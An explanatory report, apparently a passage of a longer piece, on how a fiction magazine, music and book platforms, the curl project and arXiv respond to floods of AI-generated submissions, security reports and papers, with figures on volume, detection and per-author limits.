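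Clarke rejected the obvious limits, including entry fees, identity checks and accepting work only from past authors, according to the online fiction magazine MetaStellar. Each limit would have kept out honest writers along with the spammers, and the last would have excluded every newcomer.

When submissions reopened in March 2023, Clarke had added an automated check to the magazine's own submission software. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) and earlier posts on the same blog describe how it works. The check sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only Clarke reads, while the other readers work through the main queue. Clarke bans an author only when certain that a story is generated or plagiarised. An author who very likely used AI gets a rejection and closer scrutiny next time. Wrongly flagged stories go back to the main queue after anywhere from hours to a couple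 of weeks, and the magazine has published some of them.

This saves no time overall. Clarke calls it a "pressure valve" and accepts substantial extra work to keep the magazine open to unknown writers. But it protects the main readers' attention, and the magazine has since got through much worse surges than the one that closed it to submissions.

Other rules restrict how much each author can send. The magazine refuses multiple submissions, according to The Grinder, a database of fiction markets, and makes authors wait seven days after a rejection, according to Bryme, a site that summarises submission guidelines. Together these rules limit an honest author to about one story a week. Someone can get round them by inventing a new name for each story, so they could not have replaced the separate queue. Authors must also declare that they did not use AI.

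In 2025 the magazine received 14,805 submissions, not counting those that led to bans. That was roughly 130 a month more than in 2024. The monthly number of stories that Clarke suspected but could not prove to be AI-assisted grew by about the same amount, so suspected AI work accounts for about the whole increase. This work is also getting harder to identify, because more of it is only partly generated. Clarke has had to put off plans to invite stories in other languages.

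Other magazines chose stricter limits. According to the small press Wildhouse Publishing (2026), *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* closed online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld*, more closures followed, and editors turned to sources they already trusted. *Strange Horizons* opens for short periods and in 2025 closed each one after 1,000, 500 or 300 stories, depending on the kind of submission. Its editor Wilson advised authors to submit promptly. A cap on total submissions keeps the workload manageable for staff, but it rewards speed, and a person with a language model can fill places on the first morning while other writers are still revising.

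### Deezer's uploads and its listeners

Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Wendel (2026) published these figures for the company in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. In September 2025, Deezer (2025) had counted just over 30,000 AI tracks a day, or 28% of all uploads.

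Since 2025 Deezer has used a detector to find AI tracks. It labels albums that contain them, which lets people decide whether to listen. Listeners are unlikely to know without the label, since 97% of people in a blind test could not tell two AI songs from a real one. Deezer also leaves AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. The tracks still appear in search results, but Deezer plans to let users hide them there by the end of 2026.

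Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the small share of listening to the exclusion. Exclusion probably matters more than labelling, because a label can only influence someone who has already found the album. But the gap between half of uploads and 1–3% of streams exaggerates the effect of both, because a day's new tracks compete with decades of older music and most would get few plays whoever made them. It would be fairer to compare streams of new AI tracks with streams of new human-made tracks, but Deezer has not published the latter.

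People who move to Deezer from other services provide a rough comparison. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Deezer (2026) had put the figure at 43% in June. AI music evidently reaches listeners on other services too, though 74% of streaming users in the survey believed that they had none. But one track in a collection of hundreds is weak evidence of how much people listen to AI music, and Deezer has an interest in finding a problem because it sells its detector to other companies.

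Up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that they did not come from real listeners, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a shared pool of money, in proportion to streams. If a pool of €1 million is divided among 100 million real plays, each play earns one cent. If a fraudster then uses software to add a million fake plays, the fraudster receives about €9,900 and everyone else's payment falls by about 1%.

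AI supplies the tracks for this fraud. A million plays of one unknown song would look odd, but the same million spread over 10,000 songs is only 100 plays each. The fraudster needs a large catalogue but no real listeners, so keeping the songs out of recommendations does not stop the scheme. Deezer stops it by excluding fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties. In July 2026 it also announced that it would take down AI tracks that were used for fraud or had not been played for six months.

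These measures depend on the detector. Deezer reports that the detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. If 90,000 of each were uploaded a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones. But those rates may not hold for every music generator. According to Michigan Public (2025), Deezer's researchers have acknowledged that the tool recognises songs made with certain programs and that people can bypass it. The measures also disadvantage musicians who use AI openly and have real fans, because Deezer stops recommending their music however good it is.

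### Amazon's limit on new titles

In September 2023, Amazon limited each user of its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to three new titles a day. According to Publishers Weekly, the company said it had not yet seen a spike in publishing but wanted to protect against abuse. Amazon expected the limit to affect very few publishers and let them ask for an exception.

Since September 21, 2026, Amazon KDP has let a user publish only two new titles per format per week, so the same two books can appear as ebooks, paperbacks and hardbacks. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, writes that a limit of ten titles had applied since 2025. But a week before the change, Rogelberg (2026), in *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, still reported a limit of three a day. Amazon's rule that authors must tell it about AI-generated content has not changed since 2023, according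 to a comparison of archived versions in Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026).

The first limit, three titles a day, did not prevent a large increase in new ebooks. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) puts new ebooks at more than 300,000 a month by late 2025, and the limit had been in force for most of that rise. About 2,200 accounts publishing three titles a day could have supplied all of the extra 200,000 books a month. At the new limit of two a week, it would take about 23,000 accounts. The new limit will therefore hinder the most prolific publishers, especially since Amazon also checks identities, but not a large number of people who each publish a book a month.

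No figures on the limit's effect have appeared. Amazon could measure it by checking whether accounts that used to publish more than two books a week now publish less, and whether new accounts have made up the difference. Under the limit, an established author who wants to move 30 older books to Amazon needs 15 weeks.

Fewer uploads would help other authors only if their books became easier to find. Tuhin Chakrabarty, whose study of self-published fiction found falling revenue per title, told Rogelberg that a little-known author's book may not appear among the related titles on a page because so many AI-generated books match the same search terms. Amazon could protect those limited places by changing how it ranks books, which would affect books already on sale as well as new ones. The online bookseller Kobo takes the more drastic step of rejecting 45% of the titles people try to upload, Holloway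 reports.

### Flooding as a political tactic

Some people post in volume to distract from a subject and do not care whether anyone enjoys what they write. The best evidence comes from China and predates language models. Commentators had long believed that the government paid people to argue its case online under false names, supposedly for 50 cents a post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, not Engaged Argument*, tested this with a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-east. In the emails, people reported writing almost 44,000 posts during 2013 and 2014. Nearly all the writers the researchers could identify worked for the government.

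The researchers sorted the posts by content and found very little argument. Most praised China, the Communist Party's history or other symbols of the regime. The posts came in bursts, some just after events that might have led to protests, such as riots in Xinjiang in 2013. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the posts were meant to change the subject. To check that the pattern held elsewhere, they identified likely government writers in other places and asked them, under a pretext, about such work. These suspected writers admitted to it about as often as the known writers did.

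Scaling up from Zhanggong district, the study estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year, a total that depends on how typical the district was. About half of the posts appeared on government websites, and the rest made up well under 1% of posts on commercial sites. If the tactic worked, timing must have mattered more than the yearly total, because a few thousand posts in one evening can fill a local discussion. But the study inferred the aim from what the writers posted and when, and did not measure whether readers changed the subject.

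### The argument that demand is the limit

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that making misinformation easier to produce is unlikely to increase how much of it people read, because the limit is demand. The paper argues that there is already far more misinformation online than people read, and that a small minority of users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, read most of it. They can easily find as much as they want. Everyone else mostly ignores it, and would continue to do so if there were ten times as much.

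The argument is consistent with King, Pan and Roberts, because a distracting post only has to take up space, not persuade anyone or satisfy any demand. If a discussion shows the 20 newest posts and propagandists add 19 cheerful posts for every critical one, a visitor sees one critical post per page, whatever they wanted to read. On a feed that ranks posts by reactions, the same dull praise would probably rank low unless the propagandists also faked the reactions.

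Newer work supports part of the demand argument. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website that began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found them no less persuasive than the earlier ones. AI therefore removed a limit on supply, but the study did not show that the site gained readers, and Simon and his colleagues doubt that more supply has that effect.

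Recommendation feeds are harder to reconcile with their view, because the platform chooses what people see before they ask for anything. AI Forensics, a European research group, reported in late 2025 that 354 TikTok accounts devoted to AI-generated content had published 43,000 posts in about a month, with some accounts posting up to 70 times a day. The posts drew 4.5 billion views, or roughly 105,000 each. Kapwing, a video software company, opened a new YouTube account for its *AI Slop Report* (2025) and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown as low-quality AI content. One account is a tiny sample, and the TikTok accounts may have come to the researchers' attention because they were popular, but AI content posted in volume can clearly reach very large audiences.

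Most of those videos were entertainment, though, and people who keep watching a talking cat show some demand for it. The findings show that people can be exposed to material without looking for it, which weakens the claim that only a determined minority will see the extra supply, but they don't show that a feed can make people want false news. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn that coordinated AI accounts could make a fringe opinion look widely shared. This could mislead even readers who have no taste for misinformation, so low demand would not limit the danger. The warning is a forecast, and they do not measure how often this happens.

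### How platforms ration attention

A feed that tests new videos on viewers has much the same problem as Clarkesworld, except that the audience does the reading. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe how such a feed works. It shows a new video to perhaps 100 people, passes it on to 500 if they like it, and so on. Viewers have only so much time, so the information the platform can gather about each video has an upper limit:

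information per video ≤ *c* × *V* / *N*

*V* is the number of test views available in a day, *N* is the number of new videos, and *c* is the information gained from one view. If uploads grow tenfold, the platform must either give each video a tenth as many test views or make people watch ten times as much untested material.

Testing each video on fewer viewers leads to more mistakes about which videos are good. Suppose that half of viewers finish a good video and 30% finish a mediocre one. A mediocre video will almost never reach 50% by luck with 100 test viewers, but with ten it will do so about one time in seven. Mediocre videos also become more numerous, so the lucky ones soon outnumber the good ones.

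Zou and Xu simulated three rounds of testing in which 5% of videos were good at the start and only the number of other videos grew. Selection still worked well when uploads tripled. With ten times the original number of uploads, only about 12% of the videos that reached the largest audience were good, and with 100 times, about 0.1%. When producers designed the extra videos just to pass the tests, tripling uploads cut the share of good videos to about 7%. The figures are illustrative, since they had no platform data. Their model also gives every upload the same chance, whereas a real platform can give fewer test views to an account whose last 50 videos failed.

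The harm from volume therefore depends mainly on whether a platform automatically gives each new item a share of somebody's attention. Clarkesworld and feeds that test every post do, so volume does harm there even if the audience wants none of the AI material. Deezer does not, so another 90,000 AI tracks a day can sit mostly unplayed. It also matters whether the platform allots attention by item or by sender. A person who posts 70 videos a day gets 70 chances if attention is allotted by item. If each verified sender had a fixed number of test views, that person would have to divide them among the 70 videos and would gain little from making more.

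The fake streams show that uploaders can profit from volume without any audience, so a service that pays by the play has to check the plays as well as the uploads. Where a site displays the newest posts or a count of supporters, an organised group can use volume to change what readers see without persuading anyone. Ranking by past success guards against most of this, but it favours accounts that already have a following. Clarke has kept the magazine open to unknown writers by personally reading every suspicious story, which a video site with millions of uploads could not do.

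## Security reports to the curl project

A software maintainer who dismisses a true security report may leave millions of people open to attack, whereas an editor who rejects a good story too quickly loses only that story. Somebody therefore has to check every security report properly. The maintainers of curl, a free open-source program that transfers data over the internet, have done this through two surges in reports. In 2025 a growing share of the reports was false. In 2026 most described real problems, and the maintainers had more work than ever.

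Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain curl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, estimated in a May 2026 blog post, *The pressure*, that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. Seven people handled the project's security reports in September 2025, according to his *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

### False reports and the end of payments

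From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Awards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The programme uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and cost just over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

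If each report takes an hour to check, a confirmation rate of 15% means about seven hours of work for every real flaw, and a rate of 5% means 20 hours. An hour may be too low, because a false report takes longer to disprove when it looks convincing. In December 2023 Stenberg received a neatly written report of a memory error, with a proposed fix. He read the code three times, found nothing wrong, and spent part of the day questioning the sender before closing the case. A report in May 2025 included made-up debugger output for a function that did not exist.

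In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about 20% of that year's submissions as AI junk. Discarding them would have raised the share of reports that described real flaws only from 5% to about 6%. Reports that seemed to come from people had also become worse, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of their senders.

Skilled people were already using AI to find real bugs in curl. In his weekly email of October 17, 2025, Stenberg reported that the team had worked through 809 possible problems that researchers had found with two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had fixed about 15% of them. Most of the harm from the bounty reports therefore came from their false content. A single report of an invented flaw can waste an afternoon, and a perfect filter for false reports would have solved the problem.

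Stenberg first tried to make senders more careful. He added a question to the submission form about whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned sender could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

People also urged Stenberg to charge a fee for each report. A careless sender's incentives are much the same as a spammer's. At the lowest award of $500, a report with a one-in-twenty chance of success was worth $25 on average, and a language model could write it in minutes. A $25 fee would have removed that profit, while a more careful researcher with a 15% chance would still have made $50 on average. Stenberg's objections were mostly practical. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, refunds and disputes make more work, and some people with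 real flaws to report would not or could not pay.

He ended the bounty on January 31, 2026 instead, and moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. The flow of reports dropped substantially within weeks. GitHub proved awkward for handling reports, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without payments. It then received more reports than ever, but almost none were junk.

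Ending the payments probably helped to keep junk reports away, since the people who sent them could easily have found curl again on HackerOne. But AI tools were improving in the same months. By April, when Stenberg (2026) wrote *High-Quality Chaos*, people from more than 25 other projects had told him that they saw the same change. Money also doesn't fully explain the original surge. Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports too and saw no meaningful increase, while a developer at Stenberg's talk in early 2026 described a 600% rise at a project that had never offered a bounty.

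### Why accurate reports cost more

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. The share that the team confirmed had recovered to 15–16%. Taking seven reports a week as the rate for spring 2026, Stenberg's ratios give these rough figures:

| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 | 15% | One a month |
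| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | One every six weeks |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | One a week |

Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the reports, though seven a week would take only about one working day if each required just an hour. He already worked more than 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry about his health.

A true report takes longer because it sets off a series of tasks:

1. The team reproduces the problem and decides whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. This takes hours or days and usually involves several people.
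2. They agree on its severity with the person who reported it, and write a patch.
3. They trace the change that introduced the flaw, to find out which versions it affects.
4. They write a public advisory and give the flaw a number in CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities.
5. They warn the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the fix comes out, then publish everything together.

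A false report only has to be checked, while a confirmed flaw also requires the other tasks. Suppose that checking a report takes an hour and the other tasks take ten more hours for each confirmed flaw. The reports would then have taken about five hours a week at the 2025 rate and about 17 at the spring 2026 rate. The number of reports only doubled, but the overload became worse because a larger share of them identified real flaws.

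Reports have become slower to assess. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg wrote that better reports take more time to assess, while the fix itself is usually quick. He adds in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, before they fixed anything.

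Reports also cause more strain when they claim to be about security, because the maintainers handle those before almost everything else. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of these reports turned out to describe ordinary bugs. In his weekly email in June, Stenberg mentioned apologizing to other contributors because he had not had time to review their proposed changes. By contrast, when Aisle sent a list of 160 bugs in September and stated that none was a vulnerability, the maintainers chose which ones to fix and had no deadline, according to Stenberg's email of September 25. They could do the same with many other reports if the senders labelled them correctly.

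In late May the team projected that curl might publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. It had already published 45 by September 18, when Stenberg compared the count with the projection, and it published another 24 with the October release. In an email on December 5, Stenberg counted 19 more awaiting release on December 9, which would bring the year's total to 88.

### A month without reports

The project then accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, a pause Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, but everyone else would have to wait, even to report an emergency.

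During the pause, the maintainers rested, reviewed waiting code and worked on neglected parts of the program. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Only one person tried to get round it, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored the email. CVE programme rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case arose. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited, but said he would be surprised if they had.

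At one report a day, about 30 should have built up during the pause. Only seven arrived in the first week after it, and one of those was a confirmed vulnerability. Reports were still arriving slowly three weeks after reopening, according to Stenberg's email of August 23. Some people may have given up on their findings, or there may have been fewer to report. The pause seems to have reduced the work as well as postponing it, but nobody knows whether the missing reports described anything serious.

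The relief did not last. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that security tools from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. By the next day, Aisle's system had produced 29 reports, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) on the company's website. In October, the curl project received about ten reports a day for several days.

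Since then the team has used shorter pauses. It stopped assessing reports for a few days before the September and October releases so that it could prepare those releases without interruption. In October it also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI, according to Stenberg's email of October 24.

### Sharing the work in public

On October 26 curl stopped handling security flaws of low or medium severity in private. People now report them on a public page, where anyone can help assess them or propose a fix. Only high and critical flaws stay confidential. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged to be below high severity.

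Stenberg concedes that the change does not reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share that work. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE programme allows appeals. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, another organisation can assign one, and the team then has to deal with the report anyway.

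Many newcomers have since joined the project. Stenberg wrote in an email on November 21 that more than 200 people had contributed code in 2026, a record, and that five newcomers had made at least ten changes each. Public reports gave newcomers more problems to work on, though many also had help from AI, and the rise had begun before the policy changed. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, which uses some of the capacity the policy was meant to free.

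Curl also joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source software. On November 5 the service sent a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg copied them into the public list over several days to soften the impact on the team. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the result:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
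- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was so wrong that the suggested change would have created the flaw it described.

Of the 45 findings in the batch, 41 identified real problems, but few mattered much. Most involved situations that no user had ever run into. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

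### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The same gap has opened across the software industry. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

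Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed, a little over 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The figure probably overstates the danger, because some reports are recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger recording it. If curl's batch of 45 is typical, most of the rest are also minor, but someone still has to look at thousands of reports to find the ones that aren't.

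A fix does not protect people until it reaches their computers. Debian's *CVE-2026-10536* lists a flaw that curl had fixed but remained in two stable versions of Debian, a widely used operating system. Debian's maintainers considered the flaw minor and postponed the fix in one of those versions. Publishing more flaws therefore also tells attackers about more weaknesses that some users still have.

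### The case against slowing reports

Each true report lets curl fix a flaw that was already in its code, and refusing the report would not remove the flaw. Some of these flaws are very old. The one described in curl's *CVE-2026-18924* had been there since version 7.44.0, released in 2015.

The best example of the benefit came from the same Anthropic service that later sent the 45 minor findings. On September 15, a researcher there reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward two weeks, so users had a fix on October 14. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, although an attacker would need a lot of luck to use it. If the researcher had found the flaw on July 1, the pause would have delayed the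 report by 33 days, which is longer than the 29 days between the actual report and the fix.

The risk of such a delay depends on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw in the meantime. Curl now receives detailed duplicates from separate people, which shows that different users of AI often find the same flaw. Attackers can run the same tools, so even a flaw that went unnoticed for eleven years may not be safe for another month. The risk of waiting has therefore grown along with the volume of reports that makes maintainers want to wait. Some flaws evidently remain hard to find, though, since Aisle's 29 reports came just after two other companies' tools had found nothing.

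When security reports arrive faster than the curl team can assess them, a serious flaw may wait behind minor ones, and exhausted maintainers may leave. It therefore makes more sense to let urgent reports through immediately and delay the rest than to accept them all at once.

### Removing a reward or limiting a rate

Ending the bounty deterred people who sent reports for money, whatever name or account they used. It required no identity checks and did not limit the number of valid reports. Honest researchers lost the chance of payment, but the number of confirmed flaws rose afterwards, so curl did not visibly lose their help. Ending the bounty was the right response to the junk reports of 2025, when a limit per account would have failed for the same reason as the bans.

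It could not stop the surge of 2026, because many senders had other reasons to report flaws. Some wanted to protect users. Security companies could also advertise what they found, as the title of Fort's article shows. Curl could stop crediting people who report flaws, but that would remove one of the few rewards a volunteer project can offer, and companies could still announce their own discoveries.

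A limit on reports per sender would have worked on those companies, because they don't want to hide behind new accounts. But it would also have delayed some of the most useful reports. At five reports a week, Anthropic's 45 findings would have taken nine weeks to arrive. Senders could submit the most serious findings first, but their rankings are rough. Anthropic's system rated 44 of the findings low severity, including four of the five that curl confirmed.

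This imprecision matters less when everything in the group is minor. A limit that applies only to low-severity reports could protect the team's time without delaying the flaws most likely to hurt users. Senders would have a reason to exaggerate severity, as they did when more serious flaws earned larger bounties, so someone would still have to check high-severity claims quickly. The curl team already does something similar by hand. In early December, Anthropic's service sent another 25 findings, all of low severity, and the team put them aside until after the December 9 release.

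## Submission limits in science

arXiv is the main server for preprints, research papers that scientists post before peer review, in mathematics, physics and computer science. Volunteer moderators look at every submission before it goes public. They don't referee it, but they check that it belongs in its category and meets basic scholarly standards. An ordinary paper probably takes them much less time than a security report takes the curl team, but far more papers arrive. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counts 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

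### Rules about content and authors

arXiv began with survey articles and position papers in computer science. Since October 2025, their authors have had to show that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted the paper. According to The Decoder, arXiv said that such papers used to be rare and good, but that AI had made them easy to mass-produce and many were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on referees elsewhere, who have to read the papers instead.

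On January 21, 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones, 2026). The rule places little burden on arXiv, but a capable newcomer who knows nobody in the field has to find a stranger willing to vouch for them.

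In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a reputable journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically drops this condition after three such papers.

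None of these rules stopped the growth. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026 and 40,000 in September.

### Two papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted people who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain, so arXiv set the two-paper limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

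The limit applies to all subjects combined. 闻乐 (2026) reports that it includes papers that moderators reject, because those also take up moderators' time. A paper that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count. Papers count toward the uploader's limit but not the co-authors'. Submitters may also have no more than three papers in progress at once, a rule that theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, dates to 2024. After a paper's fifth version, new versions have a separate limit of one a week.

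arXiv already had a limit for people who upload papers on behalf of others. Its help page on *third party submission* requires them to get approval for more than ten papers a day, and warns that arXiv may remove excessive numbers in bulk.

### What drove the increase

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv and two other servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to recognise later abstracts that probably had AI help. They counted an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onward, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters.

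Output from authors who adopted AI rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The smallest increase for any group was 23.7%, for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3%, for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern makes sense if AI is most helpful to authors who find it hardest to write in English.

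Kusumegi and colleagues also found that among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the reverse was true of AI-assisted papers. Moderators and referees who used to take sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work can no longer do so.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish cause and effect, and *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the percentages. An author who posts many papers is more likely to have at least one flagged by the detector. If each paper has a 10% chance of being flagged, someone who posts five in a month has a 41% chance of being counted as an "adopter". The recorded date of adoption therefore tends to fall when an author is already productive. The comment repeated the analysis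 with flags that had nothing to do with AI, including random ones, and output still appeared to rise after the first flag.

AI may well have raised output, but these percentages don't reliably measure how much. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the research, cites a study that links AI adoption to 15% higher output in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also inferred adoption from the text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) found more signs of AI in papers whose first authors posted preprints often, which could mean that AI made those authors prolific or that prolific authors were quicker to use AI.

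Contaldi (2026) examined only how many papers were submitted to arXiv, in which fields and from how many authors, without using AI detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, close to the historical rate. They then jumped, averaging 17% above the earlier trend from December 2025 to September 2026. The jump followed the release of AI models that can carry out long research tasks with little supervision.

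The increase in submissions was largest in mathematics. Mathematicians submitted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later, not counting papers also listed under computer science. Growth also sped up in theoretical particle physics but not in experimental particle physics, as one would expect if AI can help write a proof but not run a particle detector. AI is therefore the most likely cause, although one survey found that mathematicians used a popular AI coding agent less than researchers in any other field it covered.

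Contaldi's figures for mathematics also suggest how much of the growth a limit per person could prevent. He splits the number of papers into three parts:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

About two-thirds of the growth came from having more authors. Roughly another sixth came from a fall in authors per paper, from 2.33 to 2.09. Only the remaining sixth or so came from people putting their names on more papers, which is the part a monthly limit mainly affects. Dietterich may still be right about moderators' time, because a few people who submit many bad papers can take up much of it without accounting for most of the growth.

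### The first month under the limit

Submissions rose again in October 2026, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. About 21,000 people sending two papers each could have supplied them all without exceeding the author cap.

The total might have risen further without the limit, because growth had been speeding up. Year-over-year growth in mathematics submissions was 46% in July, 79% in August and 108% in September. One month is too little to separate the effect of the limit from this trend. The number of support tickets and how long papers wait would be better measures, since arXiv introduced the limit to share moderators' time fairly.

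### Counting papers or proving misconduct

Software can enforce a monthly limit because it only has to count papers, but a ban requires someone to establish what an author did. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He cited an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. If 3,000 cases took two hours each, they would keep three people busy for a year. Richardson warned that authors would have little reason to stop if arXiv pursued only a few cases.

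Because the standard of evidence is strict, the ban also catches only careless people. Someone who deletes the model's remarks and checks the references can submit 50 dull papers without much risk of a ban. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that such tools soon go out of date as AI improves and users react.

The monthly limit of two papers would stop someone from submitting 50 dull papers at once, but it would also stop someone with 50 good ones. It also treats a five-page paper the same as a 200-page one, unlike a charge based on length or complexity. It makes sense for arXiv to act against invented references as well as limit submissions, because an invented reference is a fault in a single paper, however few its author writes, while the 50 dull papers do harm only through their number.

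The endorsement rule also helps enforce the limit, because a newcomer's account is of little use until an established author vouches for it. This is a weak form of identity binding, and it does not stop existing account holders from lending their names.

### Whose allowance a paper uses

arXiv counts only the person who uploads a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that produces worthless papers for sale, can do the same. With a limit of two papers a month per submitter, a group of five can post ten.

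The limit is therefore strictest for solo authors. This is partly justified, since Contaldi finds that solo papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. But the limit also affects students who want to post several thesis chapters, one of Avasthi's examples. A student with four chapters needs two months, or longer if moderators reject one. Avasthi also describes a productive lab with three papers ready at once, but such a lab can usually ask a second member to submit the third.

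Avasthi objects that arXiv applied the limit to everyone when a small share of authors caused the trouble, and to every subject when its AI category had grown the most. The objection about subjects is weaker than the one about authors, because most of the sudden growth in 2026 came from outside AI research and a limit on AI papers alone would have missed it.

Conferences have more reason than arXiv to restrict submissions, because their referees must read each paper closely. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 23,680 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference, up from 12,957 the year before. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR began limiting each author to 25 submissions, including co-authored papers.

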